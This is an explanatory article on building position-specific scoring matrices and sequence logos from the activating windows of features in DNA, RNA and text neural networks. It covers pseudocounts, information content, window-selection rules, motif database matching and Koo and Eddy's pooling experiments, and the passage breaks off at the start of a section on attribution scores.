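# Position-specific summaries of what features respond to in neural models of DNA, RNA and text

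## What is a position-specific summary of a feature?

A position-specific summary of a feature is a table, or a drawing of a table, that shows which letters or words occur at each position in the inputs that one internal part of a neural network responds to most strongly. Genomics researchers use these summaries to find out what a network has learned from DNA or RNA. The same idea extends to networks that read text, though with more difficulty. The usual form is the position-specific scoring matrix (PSSM). Biologists used these matrices for DNA, RNA and protein motifs (short recurring patterns, such as the site that a DNA-binding protein recognises) long before deep networks existed. *DNA binding sites* (Stormo, 2000) dates the first one to 1982, though its numbers did come from a perceptron, a very simple neural network.

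### Features and activations

A sequence model is a neural network that takes a string of symbols as input. A DNA model reads the letters A, C, G and T, which stand for the four bases, and may predict whether a certain protein binds to a given stretch of DNA. RNA models do the same with U in place of T. A language model reads tokens, usually words or parts of words, and predicts a missing token or the next one. A feature is any quantity the network computes between input and output that has a value at each position of the input. Its activation is its value at one position of one input.

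The features in this literature are mostly of three kinds. A convolutional filter is a set of weights that a network slides along the sequence, giving one score per position. A neuron is a unit in a layer that computes a weighted sum of the values from the layer below and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function. A sparse-autoencoder feature, or latent, comes from a second network, which researchers train to rewrite the model's internal vectors as sums of a few features from a large set. For example, in *MotifAE Reveals Functional Motifs from Protein Language Model*, Hou, Liu and Shen trained an autoencoder with 40,960 features on the vectors of a protein model, which have 1,280 numbers for each amino acid. About 46 of the features were active at any one amino acid.

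The filter is the easiest of these to work through by hand. Koo and Eddy (2019), in *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks*, trained networks on artificial DNA sequences of 200 letters. Each letter enters the network as four numbers, a 1 for the letter present and a 0 for each of the other three. A filter 19 positions wide has 4 × 19 = 76 weights. At each placement, the network adds up the 19 weights that match the letters underneath, rescales the sum, and replaces negative results with zero. Padding the ends of the sequence keeps the output as long as the input, so one filter yields 200 activations per sequence.

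A first-layer filter therefore already looks like a scoring matrix, with one weight per letter per position. Neurons in deeper layers and sparse-autoencoder features have no such table, because their weights apply to other internal values and not to letters. One procedure works for all of them. The analyst runs the model on many sequences, notes where the feature's activation passes a chosen threshold, and cuts out the stretch of input around each of those positions, called an activating window. A filter's weights can also be converted directly into a matrix, but analysts commonly build the matrix from the sequences with the highest activations, according to *Deep Learning and Explainable AI* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025), a review of interpretability methods in genomics.

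### From windows to scores

Suppose a feature passes its threshold at eight places in a set of DNA sequences, and the analyst keeps a four-letter window at each place. Six of the windows are TGAC, one is TGAG and one is CGAC. When stacked, they form four columns. The first column has seven Ts and one C, the second eight Gs, the third eight As, and the fourth seven Cs and one G.

Dividing each count by the number of windows gives the position probability matrix. Its entry p(b, i) is the fraction of windows that have letter b in column i. In column 1, for example, this fraction is 7/8 for T and 1/8 for C.

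A share is hard to judge without knowing how common the letter is anyway. If nine letters in ten were T throughout the data, a column with 7/8 T would be unremarkable. The next step therefore divides each share by the letter's background frequency q(b) and takes the logarithm:

score(b, i) = log₂( p(b, i) / q(b) )

The table of these scores is the PSSM. An entry is positive if its letter is more common in that column than in the background, and negative if it is less common. With a uniform background, where each letter has a frequency of 1/4, T in column 1 scores log₂(3.5) = 1.81 and C scores log₂(0.5) = −1.

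| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | T 7, C 1 | G 8 | A 8 | C 7, G 1 |
| Share | T 0.875, C 0.125 | G 1 | A 1 | C 0.875, G 0.125 |
| Score | T 1.81, C −1 | G 2 | A 2 | C 1.81, G −1 |
| Information (bits) | 1.46 | 2 | 2 | 1.46 |

The names of these tables are used inconsistently. Stormo (2013), in *Modeling the specificity of protein-DNA interactions*, treats "position weight matrix" and "position-specific scoring matrix" as synonyms and notes that people disagree about the definition. Some papers also use "position weight matrix" for the table of shares. The difference matters because shares are multiplied across positions, while scores are added.

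To score a new sequence, the analyst takes one entry per position and adds them. TGAC scores 1.81 + 2 + 2 + 1.81, or 7.61 using the unrounded entries. Because the entries are base-2 logarithms of probability ratios, TGAC is 2 to the power 7.61, or 196, times as probable under the matrix as under the background. TGAG and CGAC each score 4.81. For a longer sequence, the analyst slides the matrix along and records a score at every placement, much as the network does with a filter.

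The background can change these numbers a lot. In his earlier article, Stormo gives the example of baker's yeast, whose genome is about 64% A or T. Splitting that share equally between A and T, and the rest equally between C and G, gives background frequencies of 0.32 for A and T and 0.18 for C and G. The T in column 1 and the C in column 4 have the same share, 7/8, but against the yeast background T scores 1.45 and C scores 2.28.

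A simpler summary would be a consensus sequence, which in this example is TGAC, but a consensus counts all mismatches alike. Stormo illustrates the problem with six examples of a bacterial promoter element (a promoter is the stretch of DNA where the copying of a gene into RNA begins). An exact search for the consensus TATAAT finds two of the six, and would produce a chance match about once in 4,000 letters. Finding all six requires allowing two mismatches, which produces a match about every 30 letters. A matrix can penalise a mismatch heavily in one column and lightly in another. A matrix with a suitable threshold can reproduce any consensus rule, but many matrices have no equivalent consensus.

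### Letters with a count of zero

There is no A in column 2 of the example. Its share is zero, the logarithm of zero is undefined, and if one treats it as minus infinity then a single A in that column rules out a sequence whatever its other letters are. Eight windows are thin evidence for such a strict rule. The standard remedy is to add a small invented count, a pseudocount, for every letter before computing the shares:

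p(b, i) = ( n(b, i) + ψ(b) ) / ( N + Σψ )

Here n(b, i) is the observed count of letter b in column i, ψ(b) is its pseudocount, N is the number of windows, and Σψ is the sum of the four pseudocounts. The simplest choice in *Position Weight Matrix, Gibbs Sampler, and the Associated Significance Tests* is to set each pseudocount to the letter's background frequency, so the four add up to one extra window. In the example, this gives A in column 2 a share of 0.25/9 and a score of −3.17. The score for G in the same column drops from 2 to 1.87, and the score for T in column 1 drops from 1.81 to 1.69.

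That article considers the choice a poor one when N is small, which is when pseudocounts matter most. *Position Weight Matrix or Acyclic Probabilistic Finite Automaton*, a 2024 paper on predicting binding sites, gives a different rule, in which a letter's pseudocount is its total count in all the windows divided by 10N. In the example, the letter A occurs eight times, so its pseudocount is 0.1 and its score in column 2 is −4.39. The penalty for a letter that never appears in a column therefore depends heavily on a convention, and a large negative entry in a matrix built from a few windows is not a reliable measurement of the feature. With a thousand windows, either rule hardly changes the positive entries.

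### Information content and the logo

A column in which every window has the same letter is clearly more informative than one in which all four letters are equally common. Information content puts a number on this. For a column of DNA or RNA it is

I(i) = 2 + Σ p(b, i) log₂ p(b, i)

where the sum runs over the four letters and a letter with a share of zero contributes nothing. The unit is the bit. Schneider and Stephens (1990), in *Sequence logos*, explain it through yes-or-no questions. Identifying one letter among four equally likely ones takes two questions, so a column that always holds G carries two bits. A column that is half A and half G leaves one question open and carries one bit. A column with a quarter of each letter carries none.

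In column 1 of the example, the two terms are 0.875 × log₂(0.875) = −0.17 and 0.125 × log₂(0.125) = −0.375, which leaves 1.46 bits. Columns 2 and 3 have two bits each and column 4 has 1.46, for a total of 6.91. This total equals the average score of the eight windows under the PSSM with a uniform background, where six windows score 7.61 and two score 4.81. The equality holds in general, so information content also measures how much the windows stand out, on average, from random sequence.

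The 2 in the formula is correct only for a uniform background. For other backgrounds, Stormo gives a version that uses the background letter frequencies q(b) instead, I(i) = Σ p(b, i) log₂( p(b, i) / q(b) ). Without that correction, windows drawn at random from yeast would appear to carry about 0.06 bits of information per column, though they contain no pattern.

A sequence logo shows the position probability matrix as a row of stacked letters. The height of each stack is the information content of its column, and each letter's height within the stack is proportional to its probability, with the most common letter on top. In the logo of the eight windows, the first stack is 1.46 bits tall, with a T of 1.27 bits above a C of 0.18. The next two stacks are a single G and a single A, each at the full two bits. The last stack has the same heights as the first, with a C above a G. The top letters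 spell the consensus, TGAC, and the letters below them show where some windows differ from it.

Small samples make a logo look more certain than it should. With a single window, every column would hold one letter and reach two bits. Schneider and Stephens correct for the number of sequences, and their correction completely flattens the logo of a single sequence. The usual approximation subtracts 3/(2N ln 2) bits from each column of DNA. For eight windows that is 0.27 bits, which lowers column 1 from 1.46 to 1.19 bits. Koo and Eddy's formula for filter logos has no such term, which makes little difference for a filter with hundreds of windows but matters much more for one with ten.

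### What the matrix assumes

A matrix makes sense as a summary only if the windows can be aligned, the positions are independent, and there is a single pattern. The calculation still produces a matrix when these conditions fail, and nothing in the output indicates the failure.

Alignment means that the same column holds the same part of the pattern in every window. If eight windows all come from a perfect TGAC but four of them begin one letter too early, column 2 holds four Gs and four Ts, column 3 four As and four Gs, and column 4 four Cs and four As. Each of these columns carries one bit instead of two. If the four early windows add one each of A, C, G and T to column 1, the total drops from eight bits to about 3.5, although the feature's behaviour is unchanged.

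A first-layer filter needs no separate alignment step, because each activation belongs to one exact placement of the filter. Other features do need one. For each of their protein features, Hou and colleagues took up to 1,000 stretches of 5 to 30 amino acids and used a clustering program to find a shared core of five positions, discarding stretches that did not line up with the rest. Their matrices therefore describe only the stretches that could be aligned. Patterns of variable length are harder to align. Bacterial promoters, for example, have two conserved parts with a variable gap between them, so no single set of columns fits both parts at once. Schneider and Stephens suggest a separate logo for each part, plus a chart of the spacings. Stormo points to hidden Markov models, which assign probabilities to gaps as well as to letters.

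Independence means that the letter in one column does not depend on the letter in another. A different set of windows, seven copies of TGAC and one of CGAG, gives exactly the same matrix as the original example, with seven Ts and one C in column 1 and seven Cs and one G in column 4. The unusual letters, C in column 1 and G in column 4, always occur together in the new set but never in the original, yet the two sets have the same logo. *Sequence Diversity Diagram for comparative analysis of multiple sequence alignments* illustrates this limitation for proteins, where a reader cannot tell from a logo which amino acid at one position goes with which at the next. The PSSM score of CGAG is 2 for both sets, while TGAG and CGAC score 4.81 even for the new set, which contains neither.

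For proteins that bind DNA, the assumption that positions contribute independently is still debated but seems to work reasonably well in most cases, according to *True equilibrium measurement of transcription factor-DNA binding affinities using automated polarization microscopy*. Where it fails, the matrix can be given an entry for each pair of neighbouring letters. This evidence is about the chemistry of binding, so it doesn't guarantee that the assumption holds for a network's features. A first-layer filter adds up separate contributions from each position, so independence holds for its weights. But the threshold can still make positions dependent among the windows that pass it, since a sequence with one weak letter may pass while a sequence with two does not. This could be why the original eight windows contain TGAG and CGAC but no CGAG. In deeper layers, the network can combine positions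 in any way it learns in training, such as counting a C at one position only if there is a G at another.

The third assumption is that all the windows are variants of one pattern. If a feature responds to two unrelated patterns, the counts combine them into one matrix that may resemble neither.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The matrix behind a feature's logo summarizes the inputs that activated the feature. It covers only the sequences that the analyst ran through the model and the windows that passed the threshold. It describes those windows as a group, and nobody can recover the individual windows from it. Readers can't conclude from a sharp logo alone that the feature detects the pattern or that the model uses the pattern for its output.

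If the feature detects TGAC, then TGAC should activate it in other inputs, and changing a high-scoring letter should weaken the response. The windows cannot establish this, because letters can recur in them for reasons unrelated to the feature. Suppose a feature responds to TGA and ignores whatever comes next. If most TGAs in the data are followed by C, the fourth column will still show a tall C. Dividing by the background does not remove it, because q(b) measures how common C is overall, not how common it is after TGA.

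The same problem occurs in molecular biology. T7 is a virus that infects bacteria, and it has its own RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA. When Schneider and Stephens aligned 17 natural T7 promoters, the logo held more information than they expected the polymerase to need. They made a second logo from 53 promoter variants in an experiment that tested which letters the polymerase requires, and only about half of the pattern remained. They attribute the rest to another protein that probably binds at the same place. The first logo correctly summarized the aligned sites, but about half of its pattern was unrelated to what the polymerase requires. Summaries of activating windows from a genome carry the same risk of being misread, as do those from ordinary text, where certain words regularly appear together.

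The matrix is built only from the input and the feature's activation, so it cannot show whether the model uses the pattern for its output. If the next layer multiplied the activation by zero, the windows and the logo would be the same. The literature does not always separate the claim that the model uses the pattern from the other claims. Wang and colleagues describe a matrix from top-activating sequences as the motif that the filter learned, and they also write that looking at filters can help show which patterns are "crucial for prediction". Koo and Eddy are more careful, pointing out that a picture of a filter does not specify its importance, that the network may give some filters little weight, and that even a filter with a complete motif leaves open how the network combines it with others to reach a prediction.

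## How is the matrix made from a DNA network, and which choices change it?

Most published logos of DNA filters come from one procedure, which goes back to two networks. DeepBind (Alipanahi, Delong, Weirauch and Frey, 2015) predicts which stretches of DNA or RNA a given protein binds. Basset (Kelley, Snoek and Rinn, 2016) predicts which parts of the genome are open to such proteins in a given type of cell. Both groups took the windows that strongly activated a first-layer filter and counted the letters at each position. Later groups kept the counting but changed the rule for choosing windows, and a different rule can make a filter that responds to varied sequences look as if it responds to only a few.

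### The procedure

Angermueller, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DeepCpG*, set out each step. Their network predicts DNA methylation, a chemical mark that cells attach to a C followed by a G. It reads the 1,001 letters around each such site through a first layer of 128 filters. They drew the logo of a filter as follows:

1. Write each letter of the DNA as a 1 and three 0s.
2. Slide the filter along every sequence in a chosen set. The activation at position i is a(i) = max(0, Σ w(l, b) s(i + l, b)), where the sum runs over the filter's columns l and the four letters b, w is a weight of the filter, and s is the encoded DNA.
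3. Find the filter's highest activation anywhere in the set, and keep every window whose activation is more than half of it.
4. Stack the windows, count the letters in each column and draw the logo.
5. Compare the result with databases of known motifs.

Stacking the windows of a first-layer filter requires the right offset but no search for an alignment. In the formula above, the activation at position i depends on the letters after i, but the article describes the window as centred on i. Code that followed both literally would cut each window half a filter too far to the left and lose half of the pattern. This is probably only a notation error, since the published logos include good matches to known motifs. The same mistake in an analyst's own code would blur the logo without raising an error.

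### Which windows count

Step 3 uses Basset's rule. Wesolowska-Andersen, Yu and colleagues (2020) used Basset's code in *Deep learning models predict regulatory variants in pancreatic islets* and describe the same cutoff at half of the filter's maximum. DeepBind instead took the strongest activation in each test sequence that the protein binds, according to *Deep Motif* (Lanchantin, Singh and colleagues, 2016).

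Groups working on other tasks chose different rules. *DeepHistone* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2019) predicts chemical marks on histones, the proteins that DNA winds around. *FUN-PROSE* (Nambiar, Dubinkina and colleagues, 2023) predicts how the activity of fungal genes changes with growing conditions. *Predicting the impact of sequence motifs on gene regulation using single-cell data* (Hepkema, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses a network called scover to predict gene activity from promoters. Koo and Eddy set the highest threshold relative to the maximum a filter could in principle reach.

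| Network or paper | Windows kept | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Basset, DeepCpG | Every window above 50% | Highest activation in the whole set |
| Koo and Eddy | Best window of each sequence, if above 70% | Highest activation the filter could possibly reach |
| DeepHistone | Every window at or above 90% | Highest activation in the same sequence |
| FUN-PROSE | Top 0.5% of activations, weighted by activation | All positions in all sequences |
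| scover | Best window of each sequence, if positive | Zero |

The eight windows from the earlier example show how much the rule matters. Suppose that CGAC activates the filter at just over 0.5 and the other seven windows activate it at 1.0, the highest it can reach. The table gives the results for column 1, where only CGAC has a C. The scores include pseudocounts equal to one extra window, split equally among the four letters.

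| Rule | Share of C | Information (bits) | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% of the maximum | 12.5% | 1.46 | −0.85 |
| All eight windows, weighted by activation | 6.7% | 1.65 | −1.50 |
| Above 70% of the maximum | 0% | 2 | −3 |

A reader would conclude from the first logo that the filter tolerates a C at the start, and from the third that it requires a T. Yet the filter responds to CGAC at half strength in every row. The weighted row uses one weight per window. The formula printed by Nambiar and colleagues has a separate weight for each column, taken from the activation at that column's position, which would give somewhat different shares.

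For rules that work sequence by sequence, the result in this example depends on which sequence CGAC is in. The DeepHistone and scover rules both keep CGAC and count it in full if it is the best match in its sequence, but drop it if the same sequence also contains a TGAC.

These rules also include sequences that contain nothing like the pattern. Under the DeepHistone rule, any sequence with a positive best score contributes at least one window, however weak the match. The scover rule requires a positive activation, but its filters are 12 letters wide and its promoters are 1,000 letters long, so almost every promoter will probably contain a partial match to most filters. For a filter that responds to a rare motif, most of the stack may therefore be poor matches.

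Using a fixed percentage of windows has a similar weakness. The yeast data of Nambiar and colleagues have roughly 6,500 promoters of 1,000 letters each, so the top 0.5% is about 32,500 windows for each filter, or five per promoter. If the filter detects the binding sites of a protein that has 500 of them in those promoters, the other 32,000 windows are not binding sites for that protein. Weighting by activation helps, but the sites would have to activate the filter 64 times as strongly as the other windows to make up half of the matrix.

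Under Basset's rule, fewer windows pass for a selective filter than for a permissive one. But one unusual window can set the threshold for all the others. If a single sequence activates a filter at 2.1 and the filter's ordinary matches reach only 1.0, the threshold rises to 1.05 and every ordinary match is excluded. Koo and Eddy's threshold, 70% of the highest possible activation, does not depend on the data. However, the ideal sequence for a filter may not occur in any genome, in which case few or no windows will reach the threshold.

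A threshold set as a percentage of the maximum score can also admit imperfect matches. For example, if a filter adds 1 for every letter that agrees with TGAC, a perfect match scores 4, and a window with one wrong letter scores 3 and still passes Basset's threshold. Twelve different words have exactly one wrong letter. In random DNA with equal letter frequencies, each column of the matrix therefore has the right letter in 10 out of 13 passing windows, or 77%, and carries 0.85 bits of information.

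If the network subtracts 2 from the sum before it replaces negative values with zero, the perfect match scores 2 and the near misses score 1, which is not more than half of 2. Only TGAC remains, so every column rises to two bits, although the weights have not changed. The second filter is more selective, since a near miss now gets half of the full response instead of three quarters. But the logo exaggerates the difference by making a loose preference look like an absolute requirement.

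### The sequences that are scanned

The letter frequencies of the scanned sequences also affect the matrix. If the first version of the TGAC filter scans DNA with yeast's composition, which is rich in A and T, near misses with an extra A or T become more common than those with an extra C or G. The T in column 1 rises from 77% to 85%, and the G in column 2 falls to 68%. Of the wrong letters in column 2, A has 12% and C has 7%. The filter gives these two letters the same weight, though a reader might mistake the difference for a second preference.

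Dividing by the background removes this false preference, since A and C in column 2 then both score −1.37. Some of the effect remains, since G in column 2 scores 1.92 and T in column 1 scores 1.41, while both would score 1.62 in DNA with equal base frequencies. The background also has to come from the sequences that the analyst scanned. Whole-genome frequencies are wrong for promoters, which in mammals contain more C and G than the genome as a whole.

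Hepkema and colleagues found that many of their filters matched no known motif and had logos full of G and C. They suggest that some of these filters represent motifs the network had not finished learning, while others respond to the pair CG, which is common in the promoters of active genes. They also shuffled the letters within each promoter, which destroys most motifs but preserves the composition. The network explained 15% of the variation in gene activity in human kidney cells before shuffling and about 5% after. Some of its accuracy therefore seems to come from composition alone, and a GC-rich logo from such a network need not correspond to a protein's binding site.

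Long repeats can also distort the counts. A filter that responds to AAAA activates at every position along a run of As, so under Basset's rule one run of 40 letters contributes 37 overlapping windows. A rule that allows one window per sequence counts the run once, but it also discards all but one of the real sites in a promoter that has several.

### Two strands and the ends of sequences

DNA has two strands, and a protein can bind a site on either. TGAC on one strand reads as its reverse complement, GTCA, on the other, because the letters pair up (A with T, C with G) and the strands run in opposite directions. A convolutional filter normally reads only the strand in the input. A filter for TGAC does not respond to GTCA, which differs from it at all four positions, so a network often needs a second filter for the other orientation. The two filters' logos look unrelated, and an analyst will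 count one motif as two unless they convert one logo to its reverse complement by reversing the order of the columns and swapping each letter for its partner.

Deeper features can respond to a motif in both orientations. If half of the windows contain TGAC and half contain its reverse complement, GTCA, a direct count gives two equally common letters in every column. The total information drops from eight bits to four, and the logo resembles neither sequence. To avoid this, each window is put in whichever orientation better matches the others before counting.

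A smaller problem is that near the ends of a padded sequence, a filter lies partly over positions with no letters. This affects 18 of 200 placements for the 19-letter filters and 200-letter sequences of Koo and Eddy, but only 8 of 1,000 for a 9-letter filter on a 1,000-letter sequence. The simplest remedy is to discard the incomplete windows. An analyst who keeps them has to divide the counts in each column by the number of letters in that column, because dividing by the number of windows would make the shares in the outer columns add up to less than one.

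### Comparing the matrix with known motifs

A finished matrix shows a pattern but does not identify the protein that binds it. To find a candidate, analysts compare the matrix with a database of motifs from experiments, such as JASPAR or CIS-BP. Most of these motifs belong to transcription factors, proteins that bind DNA and raise or lower gene activity. The standard program is Tomtom, which Gupta, Stamatoyannopoulos, Bailey and Noble introduced in 2007. It slides the new matrix along each database motif, normally in both orientations, scores how similar the overlapping columns are, and keeps the best position. It then estimates a p-value, the probability that a random motif would match at least as well.

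A large database will produce some good matches by chance, so the p-value needs a correction. The E-value is the p-value multiplied by the number of motifs in the database, and it estimates how many matches at least as good one filter would get by chance. The false discovery rate is the expected share of chance matches among all those accepted, and Tomtom reports it for each match as a q-value. Angermueller and colleagues accepted matches at a rate below 5% and found them for 20 of their 128 filters, so about one of the 20 should be a chance match.

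Nambiar and colleagues used a much looser threshold, an E-value below 0.5, which they equate with a p-value of 0.0007, implying a database of about 700 motifs. They matched 77 of 256 filters in a network for baker's yeast, and 87 and 68 in networks for two other fungi. But at this threshold, even a meaningless filter gets an average of 0.5 matches by chance. If chance matches were independent, about 39% of meaningless filters, or 101 out of 256, would have at least one. The real figure is lower because databases contain many similar motifs, and a filter that matches one by chance tends to match the others too. Even so, these counts are weak evidence that the filters found real binding sites. Most of the motifs also activate at preferred positions along the promoter, which is some further evidence.

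At stricter thresholds, most filters match no known motif. Wesolowska-Andersen and colleagues trained 1,000 networks on data from the pancreatic islets, the clusters of cells that make insulin. On average, 29 of 320 filters matched a known motif at a false discovery rate below 5%. Only 177 filters had activations that varied, and about 16% of those matched. The matches also varied between networks. A motif for CTCF, a protein that helps to organise the genome, appeared in 833 networks, but the motif for HNF1A, which is important in islet cells, appeared in only 418. Failing to find a motif in one network is therefore poor evidence that the motif does not matter.

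A filter that matches no known motif can still affect the predictions. Hepkema and colleagues trained ten networks of 600 filters on the kidney data and could assign 13.3% of the 6,000 filters to families of known motifs. Leaving out the unmatched filters reduced the explained variation from 15% to 9%, and from 28% to 14% in a second data set from 20 mouse tissues. These filters may represent unknown motifs, fragments of known ones or sequence composition, which cannot be distinguished by comparing the filters with the database.

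Published examples of matches warrant some caution too. Yin and colleagues show one matched logo for each of 15 tissues and cell lines, and note that the proteins they found in cancer cells have known links to those cancers. A reader cannot judge how surprising these links are without knowing how many filters matched nothing or matched proteins with no such link.

### Generating an ideal input instead

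Lanchantin and colleagues objected to DeepBind's method because its matrix depends on the particular test sequences. In *Deep Motif* they generate an input from the network itself. They start with a table that has 0.25 in every cell, so that no letter has an advantage at any position. They keep the network's weights fixed and adjust the table in small steps to maximise

P₊(S) + λ‖S‖²

where S is the table, P₊(S) is the network's predicted probability that the protein binds, and ‖S‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The second term is there to control the size of the entries, although with the plus sign as printed it keeps them small only if λ is negative. Finally they limit all entries to the range from 0 to 1, smooth them and convert the table into a matrix.

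This matrix describes the output of the whole network instead of a single filter. Lanchantin and colleagues trained a network for each of 108 sets of binding data from leukaemia cells, and JASPAR had motifs for 57 of them. The optimised tables were 101 positions long, so they cut each one into windows as long as the JASPAR motif and kept the window with the most information. Of the 57 motifs, 36 matched JASPAR at a q-value below 0.5, a threshold at which up to half of the accepted matches may be false. They also scored the sequences that each protein binds, and for 29 of the 57, their motif gave higher scores than the JASPAR motif on more than half of the sequences.

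Optimisation needs no threshold, and the composition of the scanned sequences does not affect it directly, though the network's weights still reflect its training data. However, the matrix entries are no longer frequencies. Suppose a T at some position raises the network's score by 2 and a C raises it by 1. Without the second term, optimisation pushes both entries to the limit of 1, because a column does not have to add up to 1. After rescaling, T and C each have a share of one half, and the matrix no longer shows the network's preference for T. A logo of such a matrix still has a scale in bits, but the bits no longer measure how much a set of real windows differs from random DNA.

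The optimised table is also unlike any training input, which had exactly one letter at each position. The search finds only a local optimum, so if a protein binds two different patterns, the result may show one of them or a blend. An advantage of the method is that it works on networks without filters. *Deep Motif Dashboard* (Lanchantin, Singh and colleagues, 2016) applied it to recurrent networks, which process a sequence one letter at a time instead of scanning it with filters.

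### Recent practice

Counting letters in activating windows remains common, according to a 2025 review by Wang and colleagues. Tseng, Eraslan and colleagues used Basset's version of the method in *A Mechanistically Interpretable Neural Network for Regulatory Genomics* (2024), applying it to the first-layer filters of a network called ARGMINN. They averaged the test-set windows that strongly activated each filter and dropped filters that never activated.

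Tseng and colleagues kept the extraction rule but changed the network, which they call ARGMINN. They argue that an ordinary network usually spreads a motif over several filters and layers, so no rule for choosing windows can recover it from one filter. Training therefore penalises ARGMINN whenever two filters respond to the same letters, which pushes each filter towards a motif of its own. They compared it with an ordinary convolutional network on binding data for FOXA2, a transcription factor, in a line of human liver cells. The closest match in the database was a relevant protein for four of ARGMINN's filters and two of the ordinary network's, and the ordinary network's matches were much weaker.

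## Does a clear motif show what the network has learned?

A filter's logo can be sharp or blurred for reasons that have little to do with what the whole network has learned. Many accurate networks learn only fragments of motifs in their first layer and assemble them in later ones, so their first-layer filters have poor logos even though the network recognises the motifs. The best evidence comes from an experiment by Koo and Eddy on artificial DNA. They chose the motifs themselves, so they could check each filter against them.

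### Equal accuracy, different filters

Koo and Eddy generated 25,000 random sequences of 200 letters and planted one to five motifs in each, drawn from the motifs of 12 transcription factors. The networks had to predict which factors' motifs each sequence contained. Every network had two main convolutional layers, the first with 30 filters, each 19 letters wide, and the second with 128 filters that read the output of the first.

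The main setting they varied was max-pooling, which divides a filter's row of activations into blocks and keeps only the highest activation in each. A pool size of 25 reduces a first-layer filter's 200 activations to eight, and later layers get no information about where in its block a match occurred. Networks with more pooling after the first layer had less after the second, so the final layers always received the same number of inputs.

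They measured accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the network scores a random sequence with the motif higher than a random sequence without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. They made a logo of every filter and used Tomtom, with an E-value cutoff of 0.1, to find matches among the planted motifs and in the JASPAR database. The match rates in the table are averages over five training runs.

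| Pool size | AUROC | Filters matching any JASPAR motif | Filters matching a planted motif |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no pooling) | 0.972 | 24.0% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 0.966 | 24.0% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 0.955 | 45.3% | 12.7% |
| 10 | 0.964 | 98.7% | 97.3% |
| 25 | 0.973 | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| 50 | 0.961 | 93.3% | 92.0% |
| 100 | 0.958 | 88.7% | 88.0% |

The networks with pool sizes 2 and 25 are almost equally accurate. But across five runs, only 1 of 150 filters matched a planted motif with pool size 2, compared with 147 with pool size 25. Someone who judged the network with pool size 2 by its logos would conclude that it had learned almost none of the motifs, although it could detect all 12.

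### Why fragments can be enough

Koo and Eddy explain the difference with a toy example. One filter responds to GTG and another to CAC, and the network has to distinguish three patterns: CACGTG, GTGCAC and CACNNNGTG, where N is any letter.

With a pool size of 3, two matches that are three letters apart always fall in neighbouring blocks. In CACGTG the block with CAC comes first, and in GTGCAC the block with GTG does. In CACNNNGTG the matches are six letters apart, so one block always separates them. A second-layer filter that reads three blocks at a time can therefore distinguish the three patterns. CACNGTG can still look like CACGTG, but the network can resolve such ambiguities with additional filters.

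With a pool size of 20, both matches usually fall in the same block. For CACGTG this happens at 17 of the 20 possible starting positions. The second layer then receives one high value from each filter and no information about the order of the matches or the distance between them, so it cannot distinguish the three patterns.

Training changes the weights to reduce the prediction error. If later layers can build whole motifs from fragments, the error becomes small while the first-layer filters still hold fragments, and there is little error left to drive further changes in those filters. If pooling prevents later layers from combining the fragments, the error persists until individual filters hold most of a motif. Koo and Eddy call the fragments a distributed representation and the whole motifs a localist one.

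Several variants of the experiment support this explanation:

- They kept the pool size at 2 but made the second-layer filters one block wide instead of five, so that these filters could not combine neighbouring blocks. The share of first-layer filters matching a planted motif rose from 0.7% to 74.7%, with no loss of accuracy.
- They used blocks of 50 letters that started every two positions. The second layer received as many numbers as with a pool size of 2, but each number was vague about position. The share was 89.3%, although the AUROC fell to 0.921.
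- They shortened the first-layer filters to three letters, too few for any of the motifs. With a pool size of 2 the AUROC was still 0.968, but with a pool size of 50 it fell to 0.648.

Whole motifs also appear in the layers where the explanation predicts. The network without pooling after the first layer preserves exact positions, so Koo and Eddy could make logos for the second-layer filters too, and 84.7% of these matched a planted motif. When they inserted a third convolutional layer before the first pooling step, whole motifs appeared in that layer and almost none appeared in the first two.

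The pattern held for real DNA, though less strongly. Koo and Eddy trained the same networks on 1,000-letter human sequences, with data on where the 12 proteins bind. Without pooling after the first layer, 2% of the first-layer filters matched a known motif of one of the proteins, against 74.7% with a pool size of 25. The AUROC was 0.918 for the first network and 0.903 for the second. The network with more readable filters was less accurate, probably because real DNA contains more useful patterns than 30 filters can represent with one pattern each. With 120 filters, its AUROC was 0.920.

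### Database matches and filter counts

Koo and Eddy's table also shows that a database search can be misleading. With a pool size of 4, 45% of the filters matched some motif in JASPAR, but only 13% matched one that was in the data. With a pool size of 2, 36 of the 150 filters matched a JASPAR motif, but only one filter matched a motif that was in the data. An analyst working with real DNA wouldn't know which motifs were present, and so would see only the larger figure. An E-value cutoff of 0.1 should give chance matches for at most about 10% of meaningless filters. The other false matches probably come from fragments of planted motifs that resemble parts of unrelated ones.

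Papers still use this kind of evidence. *Integrating protein and DNA embeddings for improving genome-wide transcription factor binding site prediction* reports that 160 of the 320 first-layer filters in its network, TransBind, matched a JASPAR motif at P < 0.05, and concludes that the network "learned fundamental principles of gene regulation". That may be true, but given Koo and Eddy's result, the matches cannot establish it.

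The number of filters that match a motif doesn't measure the motif's importance either. The 12 planted motifs were equally common and equally relevant to the task, yet some matched more filters than others. Koo and Eddy attribute this to how easily the network learns each motif from random starting weights. So the 36 TransBind filters that match CTCF do not show that CTCF matters more to the network than a protein with one matching filter.

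Extra filters can also end up with no motif. When Koo and Eddy raised the number of filters from 30 to 120 in the network with a pool size of 25, the share of filters that matched a planted motif fell from 98% to 88.7%. Once some filters have learned the motifs, the error is small and the others stop learning.

An untrained filter can have a logo with some structure, because choosing the windows that activate it most strongly favours certain letters whatever its weights are. In *QTFPred*, a paper on a quantum machine-learning model of protein binding, matrices for the protein JUND had an information content of 3.58 when the filters had random weights and 5.68 after training. The difference is evidence of learning, but without the random-weight control, an analyst would attribute the full 5.68 to training.

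### Scoring letters by their effect on the output

If the motif is spread over many filters, researchers can ignore the filters and calculate an attribution score for each input letter, which measures how much that letter contributes to the network's output. The most direct method is in silico mutagenesis, which changes one letter at a time and runs the network again.

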